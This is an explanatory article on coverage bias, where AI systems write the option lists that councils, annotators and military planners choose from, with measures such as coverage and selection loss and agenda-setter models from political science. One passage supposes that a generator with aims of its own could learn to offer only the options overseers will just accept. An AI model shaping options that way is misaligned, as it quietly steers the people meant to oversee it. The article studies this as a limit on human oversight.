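# Coverage bias when AI generates the options that humans choose from

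## Choosing from what an AI system proposes

Coverage bias is the systematic absence of some answers from the lists of options that AI systems write for people to choose from. A city council might ask a language model what it could do about a district that keeps flooding, get back a short list, and pick an item. The AI system is the *generator*, and the council is the *overseer*, a term for any person or group that chooses. The list that the overseer sees is the *option set*. It comes from a far larger *option space*, which contains everything that someone could have offered in answer to the same question. A *position* is a distinct answer or course of action, whatever its wording, so "build a higher flood wall" and "strengthen the barriers along the river" are two options but, for most purposes, one position.

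People who build such systems often see this arrangement as a way to keep humans in charge, and their reasoning has some force. A generator that can only propose plans cannot carry them out. Reading five plans takes far less time than writing them, and an identifiable person makes the decision and can answer for it. Colonel John Ohlund leads a US Air Force team that tests AI planning tools. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by the service's own public affairs writer, Henley, he praised the tools for working quickly "while still allowing humans to make the final decisions on the battlefield". In AI safety, the open agency model relies on the same division of labour to control very capable systems, with AI drafting plans and people choosing among them.

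Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI. They write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Both descriptions can be true at once. The council makes the final choice from the list but had no say in what went into it, so by choosing it can do no better than the best item on the list.

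### Four settings

Developers of language models rely on people's choices between answers to learn what they want. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual interface, in which an annotator talks with a model, sees two candidate answers and marks which is better, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Ordinary users also make these choices. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and the company trains on the user's pick. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is better only relative to the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong.

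*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers tools for exploring data in which either the person or the AI can take the next step. In 20 of the 36 systems reviewed, the AI offers a few options out of the full set. General chatbots do something similar when somebody asks for five names for a shop or three ways to word a complaint. A data tool may have a finite menu of charts or search methods that its user could in principle go through, but there are too many ways to word a complaint to list them all.

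Companies have begun to use AI in the same way for strategy. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* describes research that draws on interviews with senior leaders in six industry groups. It covers systems that explain trade-offs and change the options decision makers are given. These systems also learn from outcomes and adjust later sets of options. This is useful, but they can't learn from the outcome of a plan that was never proposed.

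Military staffs receive *courses of action*, the armed forces' term for candidate plans. In DASH 2, a 2025 Air Force experiment, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, though the count doesn't show how many were distinct ideas. In the follow-up, DASH 3, the Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, against 48 percent for human planners. But the humans were working on unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and the winning company had reformatted the briefing data for its software beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether good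 plans were missing from the list. The US Army also has an experimental planner, COA-GPT, which lets leaders generate and compare options, as the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes.

### Choosing and approving

Many AI systems that keep a human involved don't offer a choice among alternatives. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In its running example, an agent helps a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as a collaborator gets a draft plan and edits it directly, deleting or adding steps. A user acting as a consultant can only ask for changes,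 and the agent then rewrites the plan. In both cases the agent offers only one plan. The visual analytics review includes an even narrower case, a system that proposes merging or splitting items and gives the user some time to accept or decline.

Approving a single proposal involves a different comparison from choosing among several. A council that can only say yes or no compares the proposal with what happens if it refuses. Suppose the AI system proposes raising the flood defences, and refusing means another winter of floods. The council will probably say yes, even if most of its members would rather buy out the homes and move the residents elsewhere. If the system proposed both options, the council would choose the buy-out.

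Choosing among options gives an overseer more power than a veto does, but only if the options differ in substance. If an AI system offers a council three designs for a higher flood wall, the council has about as much power as it would with a single proposal. It can approve or reject a higher wall and choose some details of its construction.

### Choice architecture

What people choose depends partly on which options they are offered and how those options are presented. The usual name for this influence is *choice architecture*, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought into wide use with their 2008 book *Nudge*. Presentation includes order, wording, layout and the default, which is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

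Changing which options are listed can affect choices indirectly. Even an option that nobody can have may change the choice among the others. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which noticing one option brings others to mind. The paper uses abstract options, but a restaurant menu can illustrate the mechanism. A diner notices the soup, which brings to mind the stew, which the diner prefers and orders. Suppose the menu also lists a sold-out steak that the diner would have liked best of all. If the diner notices the steak together with the soup, attention stays on the steak, the stew never comes to mind, and the diner ends up with soup. This result is theoretical, so it establishes that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

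Ji (2026) goes further in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that the space of options is "not a neutral menu awaiting choice". AI systems can make some futures look realistic and others less visible through the way they rank paths and format options. Ji distinguishes selecting an option from *opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for facing a transformative and often irreversible decision while knowing what it rules out. A person can select from a long list without opting in this sense, because the terms of the decision were already set. Ji is mainly concerned with careers and life plans, where people are still working out what they want. A council deciding about a flood plain may have firmer goals, but it also considers the decision in the terms that the list provides.

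### How a language model produces options

A canteen manager decides what goes on a menu. When a language model writes the list, nobody goes through it item by item beforehand, and its make-up depends on probabilities. The model is, at bottom, a probability distribution over texts. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability for each token that might come next. As Lambert sets it out, the probability of a whole text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the product of these steps:

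$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called *sampling*, is why the same question can get different answers.

Many texts express the same position, so the probability that an answer takes a given position is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Suppose the city asks for a single option for the flooded district, and the positions have these invented probabilities: "raise the defences" 0.60, "tighten building rules" 0.25, "buy out homes" 0.10, "hold a residents' vote" 0.04 and "take no action" 0.01.

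Developers can make the draws more or less adventurous with a setting by the name of *temperature*. The idea is older than language models, and *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces it to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule. At temperature $\tau$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

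A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always produces the most likely one. Higher values make the probabilities more even. The table applies this rule to the flood example.

| Position | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
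| Tighten building rules | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Buy out homes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Hold a residents' vote | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Take no action | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Real systems apply temperature to each token rather than to whole positions, so the outer columns only roughly illustrate its effect. In those columns, the residents' vote comes up about once in 270 draws at the low temperature and about once in 9 at the high one.

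The council may not be able to set the temperature. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common temperature range when developers sample many answers for training, but users of finished products often cannot change the setting. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for software developers, Anthropic's newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error when a request includes a temperature, and Google's Gemini ignores it. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, also lists the removal of the setting among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7.

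The probabilities themselves come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it in several ways, among them *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which puts the annotators' choices to work. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score $r$. For every pair that an annotator has compared, training reduces the quantity

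$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, so the scores come to track what annotators picked. The developers then adjust the language model so that it tends to produce answers with high scores. Each of these comparisons is between answers that somebody saw, a limit that led the researchers behind the Community Alignment study to vary the answers on purpose. It also means that the generator writing the council's list is partly a product of earlier choices from earlier lists.

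Suppose the city asks for three options and gets higher defences, stricter building rules and a buy-out. The list is sensible, but nothing on it shows that a residents' vote is missing, and officials can't tell from it whether the model left the vote out by chance this once or omits it nearly every time. If they ask again tomorrow, they may well get the same three options. Comparing lists with other cities that put the same question to the same model may not help much either, because all the lists are drawn from the same probabilities. A low probability is not in itself a fault, since 0.01 may be the right probability for doing nothing about a flood.

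## What counts as coverage bias

The model has a coverage bias if it proposes residents' votes, and perhaps similar measures, less often than their merit, feasibility or public support would lead one to expect. Even without this bias, a vote could still be missing from the council's list by chance, or because hardly anyone in the city wants one.

### Four measures

Two of the measures compare an option set with a *reference set*, the list of positions against which someone checks it. Let $S$ be the distinct positions in the option set and $R$ the positions in the reference set. The formulas come from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to make AI systems reflect people's differing views:

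$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S|}$$

*Coverage* is the share of the reference set that the option set contains, and *validity* is the share of the option set that belongs to the reference set. If the five flood positions are the reference set, a list with higher defences, stricter building rules and an appeal to residents to stay cheerful has a coverage of 2/5 and a validity of 2/3. Wu and Bodhwani want the two reported together, because a generator can raise its coverage by writing more options, sensible or not.

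Coverage describes a single list. The *inclusion rate* describes the generator: it is how often a given position appears when the generator writes many lists. Suppose the generator draws $k$ options independently and a position has probability $p$ on each draw. One draw misses the position with probability $1-p$, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the inclusion rate is

$$r = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

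The table shows this for the flood example with four draws. The last column gives invented values that one overseer might place on each position.

| Position | Probability per draw | Inclusion rate, four draws | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences | 0.60 | 0.97 | 6 |
| Tighten building rules | 0.25 | 0.68 | 5 |
| Buy out homes | 0.10 | 0.34 | 10 |
| Hold a residents' vote | 0.04 | 0.15 | 4 |
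| Take no action | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |

The inclusion rates add up to 2.2, so a list of four options contains 2.2 distinct positions on average, and the rest are repeats. Dividing 2.2 by the total of five positions gives an average coverage of 0.44. The formula for inclusion rates holds only when the options are drawn independently. A model that writes four options together usually avoids repeating itself, and in that case the only way to find the inclusion rates is to request many lists and count how many include each position.

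*Selection loss* puts a price on the gaps. With $v(x)$ for the value of an option to the overseer and $X$ for the whole option space, it is

$$L = \max_{x \in X} v(x) - \max_{x \in S} v(x)$$

The loss from a list is the value of the best option that anyone could have offered, minus the value of the best option on the list. In the flood example, 34 percent of lists include a buy-out, and their loss is zero. On nearly all the others, the best option is higher defences, and the loss is 4 points. Fewer than one list in a hundred has neither option. The expected loss is about 2.6 points out of a possible 10.

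A list with higher coverage can also have a higher selection loss. For this overseer, a list that contains only a buy-out has a coverage of 0.2 and a selection loss of 0, while a list of the other four positions has a coverage of 0.8 and a selection loss of 4. High coverage is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which position the overseer will want.

### Chance and pattern

A generator that gives every position the same probability will still leave some out. If each of the five positions had a probability of 0.2, four independent draws would include any given one 59 percent of the time, and the average list would lack about two of the five. One list without a vote is therefore very weak evidence of bias. Ten such lists in a row are better evidence, because the even generator would produce them about once in 7,500 tries, whereas the generator in the table would do so about once in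 five.

Another way to allow for chance is to compare a model's coverage with that of an equally large sample of human answers. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did this for several open-ended tasks, including thinking of uses for everyday objects. They turned each answer into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer landed near it. Then they repeated the count with a second human sample in place of the model's answers. At a temperature of 1, five small open-weight models covered on average 50 percent of the human answers to the object task, while the second human sample covered 89 percent. Chance in sampling can explain the 11 percent that the second human sample missed, but little of the remaining 39 percentage points that the models missed.

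About 92 percent of the models' answers were valid, meaning that they fell near a human answer, slightly more than the 90 percent for the second human sample. At a temperature of 0.3, validity rose to 97 percent but coverage fell to 21 percent. An overseer who checks only whether each item makes sense would therefore prefer the setting with less coverage. Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between models and people was widest for unusual answers, those far from the centre of what people wrote.

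Survey researchers have long distinguished low coverage from coverage *bias*. Many face-to-face surveys draw their sample from a list of homes that fieldworkers compile by walking or driving around an area. *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing* (Eckman and Kreuter, 2013) estimates that this kind of listing misses 13.6 percent of homes, which is its undercoverage rate. The estimate comes from having a second set of fieldworkers list areas that a large US fertility survey had already covered. If the missed homes were just like the others, the survey's averages would stay the same. But the fieldworkers tended to miss flats in shared buildings and homes in rural areas, which biased the survey's estimates of income, pregnancies and birth control use.

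For option sets, the counterpart is a difference in inclusion rates between kinds of position. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured such differences for climate policy. They asked 29 models roughly "what is the best concrete solution to the climate crisis?" in 64 different wordings, 50 times per wording, and recorded which topics came up. The share of the 50 answers that mention a topic is its inclusion rate for a single draw. They then compared models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy, by a factor of about 45 in larger models, and lowered the odds for socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems. The comparison covered eight model families, and chance would not produce such a trend.

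The trend alone doesn't establish coverage bias either, since renewable energy may deserve its prominence. To make the case for bias, Peter and colleagues draw on the climate literature, where they find that social changes are often quicker and cheaper than technical fixes alone. A reader who rejects that judgement can accept every number in the study and still deny that the models are biased. Coverage bias is defined in terms of merit, feasibility or support, so inclusion rates can't establish it without a view on one of these.

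### Neighbouring problems

An overseer can end up with a poor choice for reasons that have nothing to do with coverage. If $c$ is the option that the overseer picks, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\max_{x \in X} v(x) - v(c) = \underbrace{\max_{x \in X} v(x) - \max_{x \in S} v(x)}_{\text{selection loss}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S} v(x) - v(c)}_{\text{loss in choosing}}$$

The first part depends on what is on the list, and the second depends on what the overseer does with it. Order effects and framing effects belong to the second. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) makes this distinction by describing a choice problem as a pair $(A, f)$. Coverage is a property of $A$, the set of alternatives. The *frame* $f$ is any visible information, such as order or a default, that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment.

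One of their models shows why this distinction matters. In it, a decision maker considers only the first few alternatives and picks the best of those. Suppose the council reads only the first two options on a list of stricter rules, higher defences and buy-outs, in that order. It picks higher defences. If the stricter rules are removed, the council reads as far as buy-outs and picks those instead. Coverage fell, but the council got a better result. The selection loss was zero both times because buy-outs, the best option, were on both lists, so the whole improvement came from the frame. An option that sits unread in fortieth place is therefore a framing problem. It may be just as serious in practice as a missing option, but reordering the list can fix only the unread one.

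*Automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too much while other options are visible, also causes a loss in choosing. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, an essay on military targeting by a US Army Reserve officer, distinguishes it sharply from cases "in which options never appear at all". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews of Patriot air defence missiles trusted the system's automatic threat labels over the contrary human observations they had, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. By contrast, when a targeting system filters out other candidates beforehand and puts forward a single building, even a more sceptical commander has no alternatives to consider. Talbert concludes that the two failures need different remedies. Training people to doubt recommendations helps against automation bias, but for missing options, military doctrine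 has to oblige the system to put forward competing hypotheses and alternative targets, even if this slows decisions.

A further problem arises when the overseer already has a menu and the AI misreads it. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI agent that recommends the best item from its own interpretation of the menu. The interpretation may omit items or add some that were never there. The paper gives the example of somebody who asks for the most interesting paper in the economics literature on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. The person can catch this error because they know, or can look up, what was on the menu. A council that asks an AI system to write the menu can't check for errors this way, because there is no earlier menu to compare the result with.

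Low variety is easy to confuse with coverage bias because the two often go together. Researchers on recommender systems, the software that picks news articles or films for users, commonly measure variety by how much the items in a list differ from one another. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls such measures descriptive and contrasts them with normative ones, which assess whether the list includes the voices and opinions that a democracy needs. A list of flood protection options with a concrete wall, an earth bank, an inflatable barrier and a pumping station scores well on differences between items, but all four are ways to keep the water out, and none involves moving residents elsewhere.

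Political slant is also distinct from coverage bias. A generator that favors neither side may still give a bland middle answer every time and leave out all other views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared slant and coverage in seven models using OvertonBench, its test of how many viewpoints a model's answer represents. The models that represented more viewpoints tended to be the ones that people in an earlier study had judged more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to give that number much weight, but the result doesn't support the idea that neutral models cover more viewpoints. The poverty questions in Peter and colleagues' study also show the difference between slant and coverage. Post-training made universal basic income much more likely to come up and landlord reform much less likely. Both ideas draw most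 of their support from the left, so a single left-right score would miss the change.

### Hard cases

The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, an entry in a glossary for survey researchers, describes four ways a list can fail to match the population it represents. The list can omit units, include units that don't belong, use several entries for the same unit, or combine several units into one entry. A set of options can have any of these faults, and the definition of coverage bias is hard to apply mostly when it's unclear which fault has occurred.

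**Infeasible and harmful options.** Omitting an infeasible option, such as a dam on a river the city doesn't control, doesn't lower coverage, because the option doesn't belong in the reference set. But "infeasible" can be used to excuse almost any omission. One check is whether the reason applies evenly. If a generator leaves out buy-outs because of the expense and then proposes a wall that costs more, expense doesn't explain the omission. Much the same is true of harmful options. Peter and colleagues accept that some exclusions are ethically desirable and that pushing for the greatest possible diversity would bring back toxic material. They add that somebody still has to decide what is harmful and what is valuable, and that narrowing the question to one field, such as climate policy, makes this easier but doesn't settle who has the authority to decide. A generator's operator can at least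 state what it excludes and why, so that the council can object.

**Fringe views.** *False balance* means presenting a fringe claim as if it were as credible as a well-supported one. This happens easily in lists because every item gets its own line and the lines look alike. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbots that drew their answers from fringe scientific material, and warns that such answers look knowledgeable to people who can't judge them. The paper also notes that everyday talk is full of disreputable opinion, so developers have to filter what a model learns from it, and that whoever controls the filter could use it to promote fringe views instead. At least on settled science, models don't seem to produce false balance by default. The models tested in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) did not resort to it when users doubted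 a scientific consensus, although some avoided it for reasons that might not apply to other subjects.

A false claim, such as "The river has never flooded" when the records show otherwise, doesn't belong on any list, however many people believe it. But also removing the action "Take no action" would be a real omission, because a council might choose it if it has more urgent uses for the money, without believing anything false about the river.

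Coverage counts positions, so four descriptions of a higher flood wall count as one. Deciding whether two options are the same position is harder. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026), which studies how floods of near-identical posts distort social media feeds, argues that no threshold reliably separates duplicates from independent content, because similarity is a matter of degree. Similarity also doesn't carry over along a chain. A concrete wall resembles an earth bank, an earth bank resembles a planted slope, and a planted slope resembles a restored wetland with no houses on it, but the wall and the wetland are opposite policies. The paper proposes grouping items at many different thresholds and averaging the results. At each threshold, every group of equivalent items gets an equal share of the weight, which is split equally among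 its members. For example, if a list has three flood walls, a buy-out and a building rule, and the threshold groups only the walls together, each wall gets 1/9 and the other two options get 1/3 each. For coverage, the simplest version is to count positions at two or three levels of detail and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

**Compromises.** A plan to raise the defences now and buy homes as they come up for sale seems to cover two positions. In some tasks this is the goal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates deliberation among Swiss lawmakers from the same party and examines how much of the party's range of views their joint statement captures. A single text can represent several factions in this way, but it gives an overseer only one option.

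*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) provides evidence that compromises should count as positions of their own. The study took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added a compromise and a reframed alternative that gets around the dilemma. Five people judged each dilemma, and the majority counted as the human choice. When humans had written the additions, the majority chose the compromise in 35 percent of dilemmas and the reframed option in 26 percent. The original two options therefore left out the majority's choice in about 60 percent of dilemmas, which suggests that short lists can have a substantial selection loss. In the other 40 percent or so, the majority chose one of the original two, so a list that replaced both with the compromise would have left out their choice.

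**Weak statements.** Some options are on the list but only weakly stated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measures this for the values that bear on medical decisions. The models mentioned 85 percent of the relevant values, weighted by what physicians said, but reached only 0.62 on a score that also accounts for emphasis. OvertonBench counts a viewpoint as covered only if the people who hold it rate their representation in the answer at 4 or more out of 5 on average. For options that someone will carry out, it is enough to ask whether the people who favour a position would get what they wanted if the overseer picked the item. "Buy out homes" passes this test even in small print at the bottom of the list, because the small print is a matter of framing. If the closest item is "Consider relocation advice where appropriate", the buy-out counts as missing, since picking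 that item would not give its supporters what they wanted.

### Choosing the reference set

Coverage can't be calculated until someone names the reference set. Eckman and Kreuter make a similar point about their own field, where every study of missing homes has to assume that some other list is correct, often with little evidence. Suppose the generator gives the council three options: higher defences, stricter rules and buy-outs. The table scores this list against four invented reference sets.

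| Reference set | Positions in it | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views that residents hold | Defences, rules, buy-outs, vote, no action | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Views that flood engineers defend | Defences, rules, buy-outs, upstream storage | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Actions open to the city | Defences, rules, vote, no action | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| What the council would want on reflection | Buy-outs, vote, upstream storage | 0.33 | 0.33 |

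*Views that people hold* have the advantage that researchers can collect them, but researchers must first choose a unit. Poole-Dayan and colleagues group people by which statements they agree with, so a position is roughly what a cluster of people agrees on. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks free-form crowd answers into small non-overlapping claims and counts those, which produces much longer lists. Researchers must also decide which people to ask, since the flooded district and the rest of the city may want different things. Wu and Bodhwani point out a deeper limit, which is that respondents can't select viewpoints that were never among the candidates. If residents have only discussed walls, a survey of them will yield a reference set full of walls, and a generator that proposes walls will score very well.

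*Views that experts defend* can fill that gap, as upstream storage does in the table, and they exclude claims that the evidence rules out. Physicians are a sensible reference for which considerations matter in a clinical decision. But expertise in hydrology doesn't settle whether a neighbourhood should be moved, and members of a profession can all overlook the same thing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition of a "reasonable" answer that combines experts' and laypeople's standards. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Under this definition, a popular falsehood can count as reasonable.

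*Feasible actions* fit the council's task best, because the council has to act, not just hold an opinion. In a news app, this reference set already exists as the pool of articles the software picks from. No such pool exists for flood plans, and nobody can list every feasible action. What is feasible also depends on the council's own decisions. Buy-outs may exceed this year's budget but become affordable if the council borrows.

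*What the overseer would want on reflection* comes closest to what selection loss measures, and it is the hardest to find out. People often don't know they would prefer a compromise until somebody describes one. If a generator offers only the options it predicts the overseer would want on reflection, the prediction may be wrong, and the overseer would have no way of noticing.

For a decision like the council's, it seems best to combine the views that residents hold with those that engineers defend, then remove whatever the city cannot do, giving a written reason for each removal. This method leaves out ideas that neither group has had, but an outsider can check every step. The overseer's considered wishes are better used to judge the result, through selection loss, than to draw up the list.

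### Weighting the positions

The formula for coverage counts every position in the reference set equally. A weighted version gives each position $j$ a weight $w_j$:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S \cap R} w_j}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}$$

Positions are usually weighted by support, the share of people who hold them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a question about gun control in the United States, on which they found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer reflects only two of them, a call for stricter laws, which 61 percent of participants held, and a mixed position, which 5 percent held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, with equal weights and 0.66 with weights by support.

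When positions are weighted by support, the coverage score is the share of people who would find their own view on the list. In the example, a third of participants would not find theirs. This weighting suits a list from which many people each choose for themselves. It also keeps a long tail of very rare views from dragging down the score, which is the reason Poole-Dayan and colleagues give for offering it. Wu and Bodhwani note that when all perspectives count the same, splitting one into two increases its influence. For example, if "raise the defences" is split into "build a higher wall" and "install movable barriers", a list with both of these and stricter rules goes from covering 2 positions in 5 to covering 3 in 6, even though the council has nothing new to choose. Weighting by support avoids this because the original position's support is divided between the two new ones, so the total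 score doesn't change.

The argument for equal weights is that the council would probably have thought of the popular options anyway, so a list containing only those can score high on support while offering nothing new. Support also depends on what people had heard of when asked. Equal weights have a weakness, which is that splitting an option into near-copies gives it extra weight, but there are remedies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which deals with how models learn from human choices, weights each alternative by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other, so two near-copies share a region. Fixing the reference set before anyone sees the generator's output is a cruder safeguard, but it is often enough.

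In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) trace the disagreement to political theory, deriving different targets for news recommendation from different models of democracy. A participatory model, in which the media should reflect society as it is, calls for representing views in proportion to their support. A deliberative model, in which citizens should weigh opposing arguments before they agree on anything, calls for equal representation. A critical model, which aims to correct imbalances of power, calls for giving the least heard views the most room. Vrijenhoek and colleagues think none of these models is inherently better and leave the choice to each media company.

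A council that asks for options is usually closer to the deliberative case, because it will debate the list before it votes and can consider a position that gets only one line. Weighting positions equally is therefore the better main measure here. Positions should need a minimum level of support or expert backing to enter the reference set, so that rare and groundless views don't dominate it. The support-weighted figure should be reported too, because a list can cover four out of five positions and still omit the one that most residents want.

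## Why the person choosing cannot easily repair a narrow set

A council that dislikes its list can ask for another one, ring an engineer or write in an idea of its own. If overseers did this reliably, coverage bias would cost them a little time and not much else. The case for worrying about it rests on four premises:

1. The overseer chooses only from the list.
2. Something outside the list would serve the overseer better.
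3. The overseer doesn't notice that it is missing.
4. The overseer doesn't add it.

When a list omits a better option, the overseer can recover the resulting selection loss by suspecting a gap and then filling it. If overseers suspect a gap half the time, and half of those who suspect one think of the missing option, three quarters of the losses remain, although neither failure is especially bad by itself. This estimate is a little too pessimistic, because someone who already has a firm idea can write it in without asking whether the list is complete.

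How well the premises hold depends on the setting. An annotator who compares two answers for a reward model usually cannot add a third. A council can always propose another plan, so its list limits it only to the extent that lack of time, habit or limited imagination keeps it from doing so.

### How far a list limits the choice

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the strictest case, a local referendum on spending. An *agenda setter*, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, the law prescribes a fallback, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Voters can't hold out for a moderate budget because nobody else can propose one.

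Let $m$ be a voter's ideal level of spending and $q$ a fallback below it. If the voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending, a proposal $x$ is acceptable when it lies no further from the ideal than the fallback does:

$$|x - m| \le |q - m|$$

The highest acceptable proposal is therefore $2m - q$. For example, a voter whose ideal spending is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 will accept anything up to 9 if a no vote means spending of 1, but only up to 6 if a no vote means 4. A setter who proposes exactly the limit takes the whole gain, since the voter ends up as far from 5 as if there had been no proposal.

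The worse the fallback, then, the more the setter can get. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The shabbier the old bridge, the more voters will approve spending on a new one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on the state of the old one, as long as replacing it is worthwhile. Oddly, the model also implies that most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because they no longer face the threat of having no service.

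Oregon's school budgets offered a way to test this. Districts could spend up to a statutory amount without a vote and needed voters' approval for anything more. The amount was tied to the district's 1916 spending, so it varied widely and was zero in many districts. From 1987 to 1990, under a later rule, a district that lost its vote kept at least the previous year's budget. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this higher fallback sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they voted no.

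An AI system that offers a list gives the overseer more choice than a referendum gives voters, but how much more depends on where the options lie. The table uses the same scale for a council that would ideally spend 5 on flood protection. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, the council says yes when it is indifferent.

| What the council sees | Result if the fallback is 1 | Result if the fallback is 4 |
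|---|---|---|
| 9 | Accepts 9 | Refuses and stays at 4 |
| 6 | Accepts 6 | Accepts 6 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Picks 7 | Refuses and stays at 4 |
| 3, 5 and 9 | Picks 5 | Picks 5 |

The list of 7, 8 and 9 is no better for the council than a single proposal of 7. A good fallback protects the council from the worst results, but it can't supply the missing 5. For a council that uses a language model, the fallback is whatever it can do without the model. A council with planning staff and a half-finished draft of its own can reject a poor list more easily than one that has dismissed its planners.

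This arithmetic does not depend on the setter's motives. A generator with no preference about flood spending leaves the council in the same position if the plans it is most likely to produce happen to be expensive. Motives make the setter more precise. Romer and Rosenthal's setter knows the voters' preferences and proposes the most spending they will accept, and a generator with aims of its own might learn to do the same. A list that is narrow by accident will usually be less exploitative, and will sometimes be so far from what the council wants that the council rejects every plan.

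The model also covers only a single vote, with full turnout and no uncertainty. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But allowing more votes doesn't necessarily help the voters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let a setter make a series of proposals, each fitted to whatever the earlier votes have left in place. The setter can't make binding promises about later proposals, and the voters are sophisticated, yet she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The result needs a condition on preferences that holds in many rich policy spaces, including disputes over how to divide something. It suggests that repeatedly asking the same source for revisions is a weak safeguard when that source favours a particular outcome.

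A choice can also narrow in stages. Suppose nine councillors are considering a higher wall, stricter building rules and buy-outs. Four rank the options in that order. Three prefer buy-outs, then rules, then the wall. The other two prefer rules, then the wall, then buy-outs. In one-on-one votes, stricter rules would beat the wall by 5 to 4 and buy-outs by 6 to 3. But suppose the chair first asks whether to fund a major project (the wall or buy-outs) or only change the rules. If each councillor votes for the group that contains their favourite, the major project wins by 7 to 2, and the wall then beats buy-outs by 6 to 3. The council builds a wall that most of its members like less than stricter rules, even though nobody hid an option or changed their mind.

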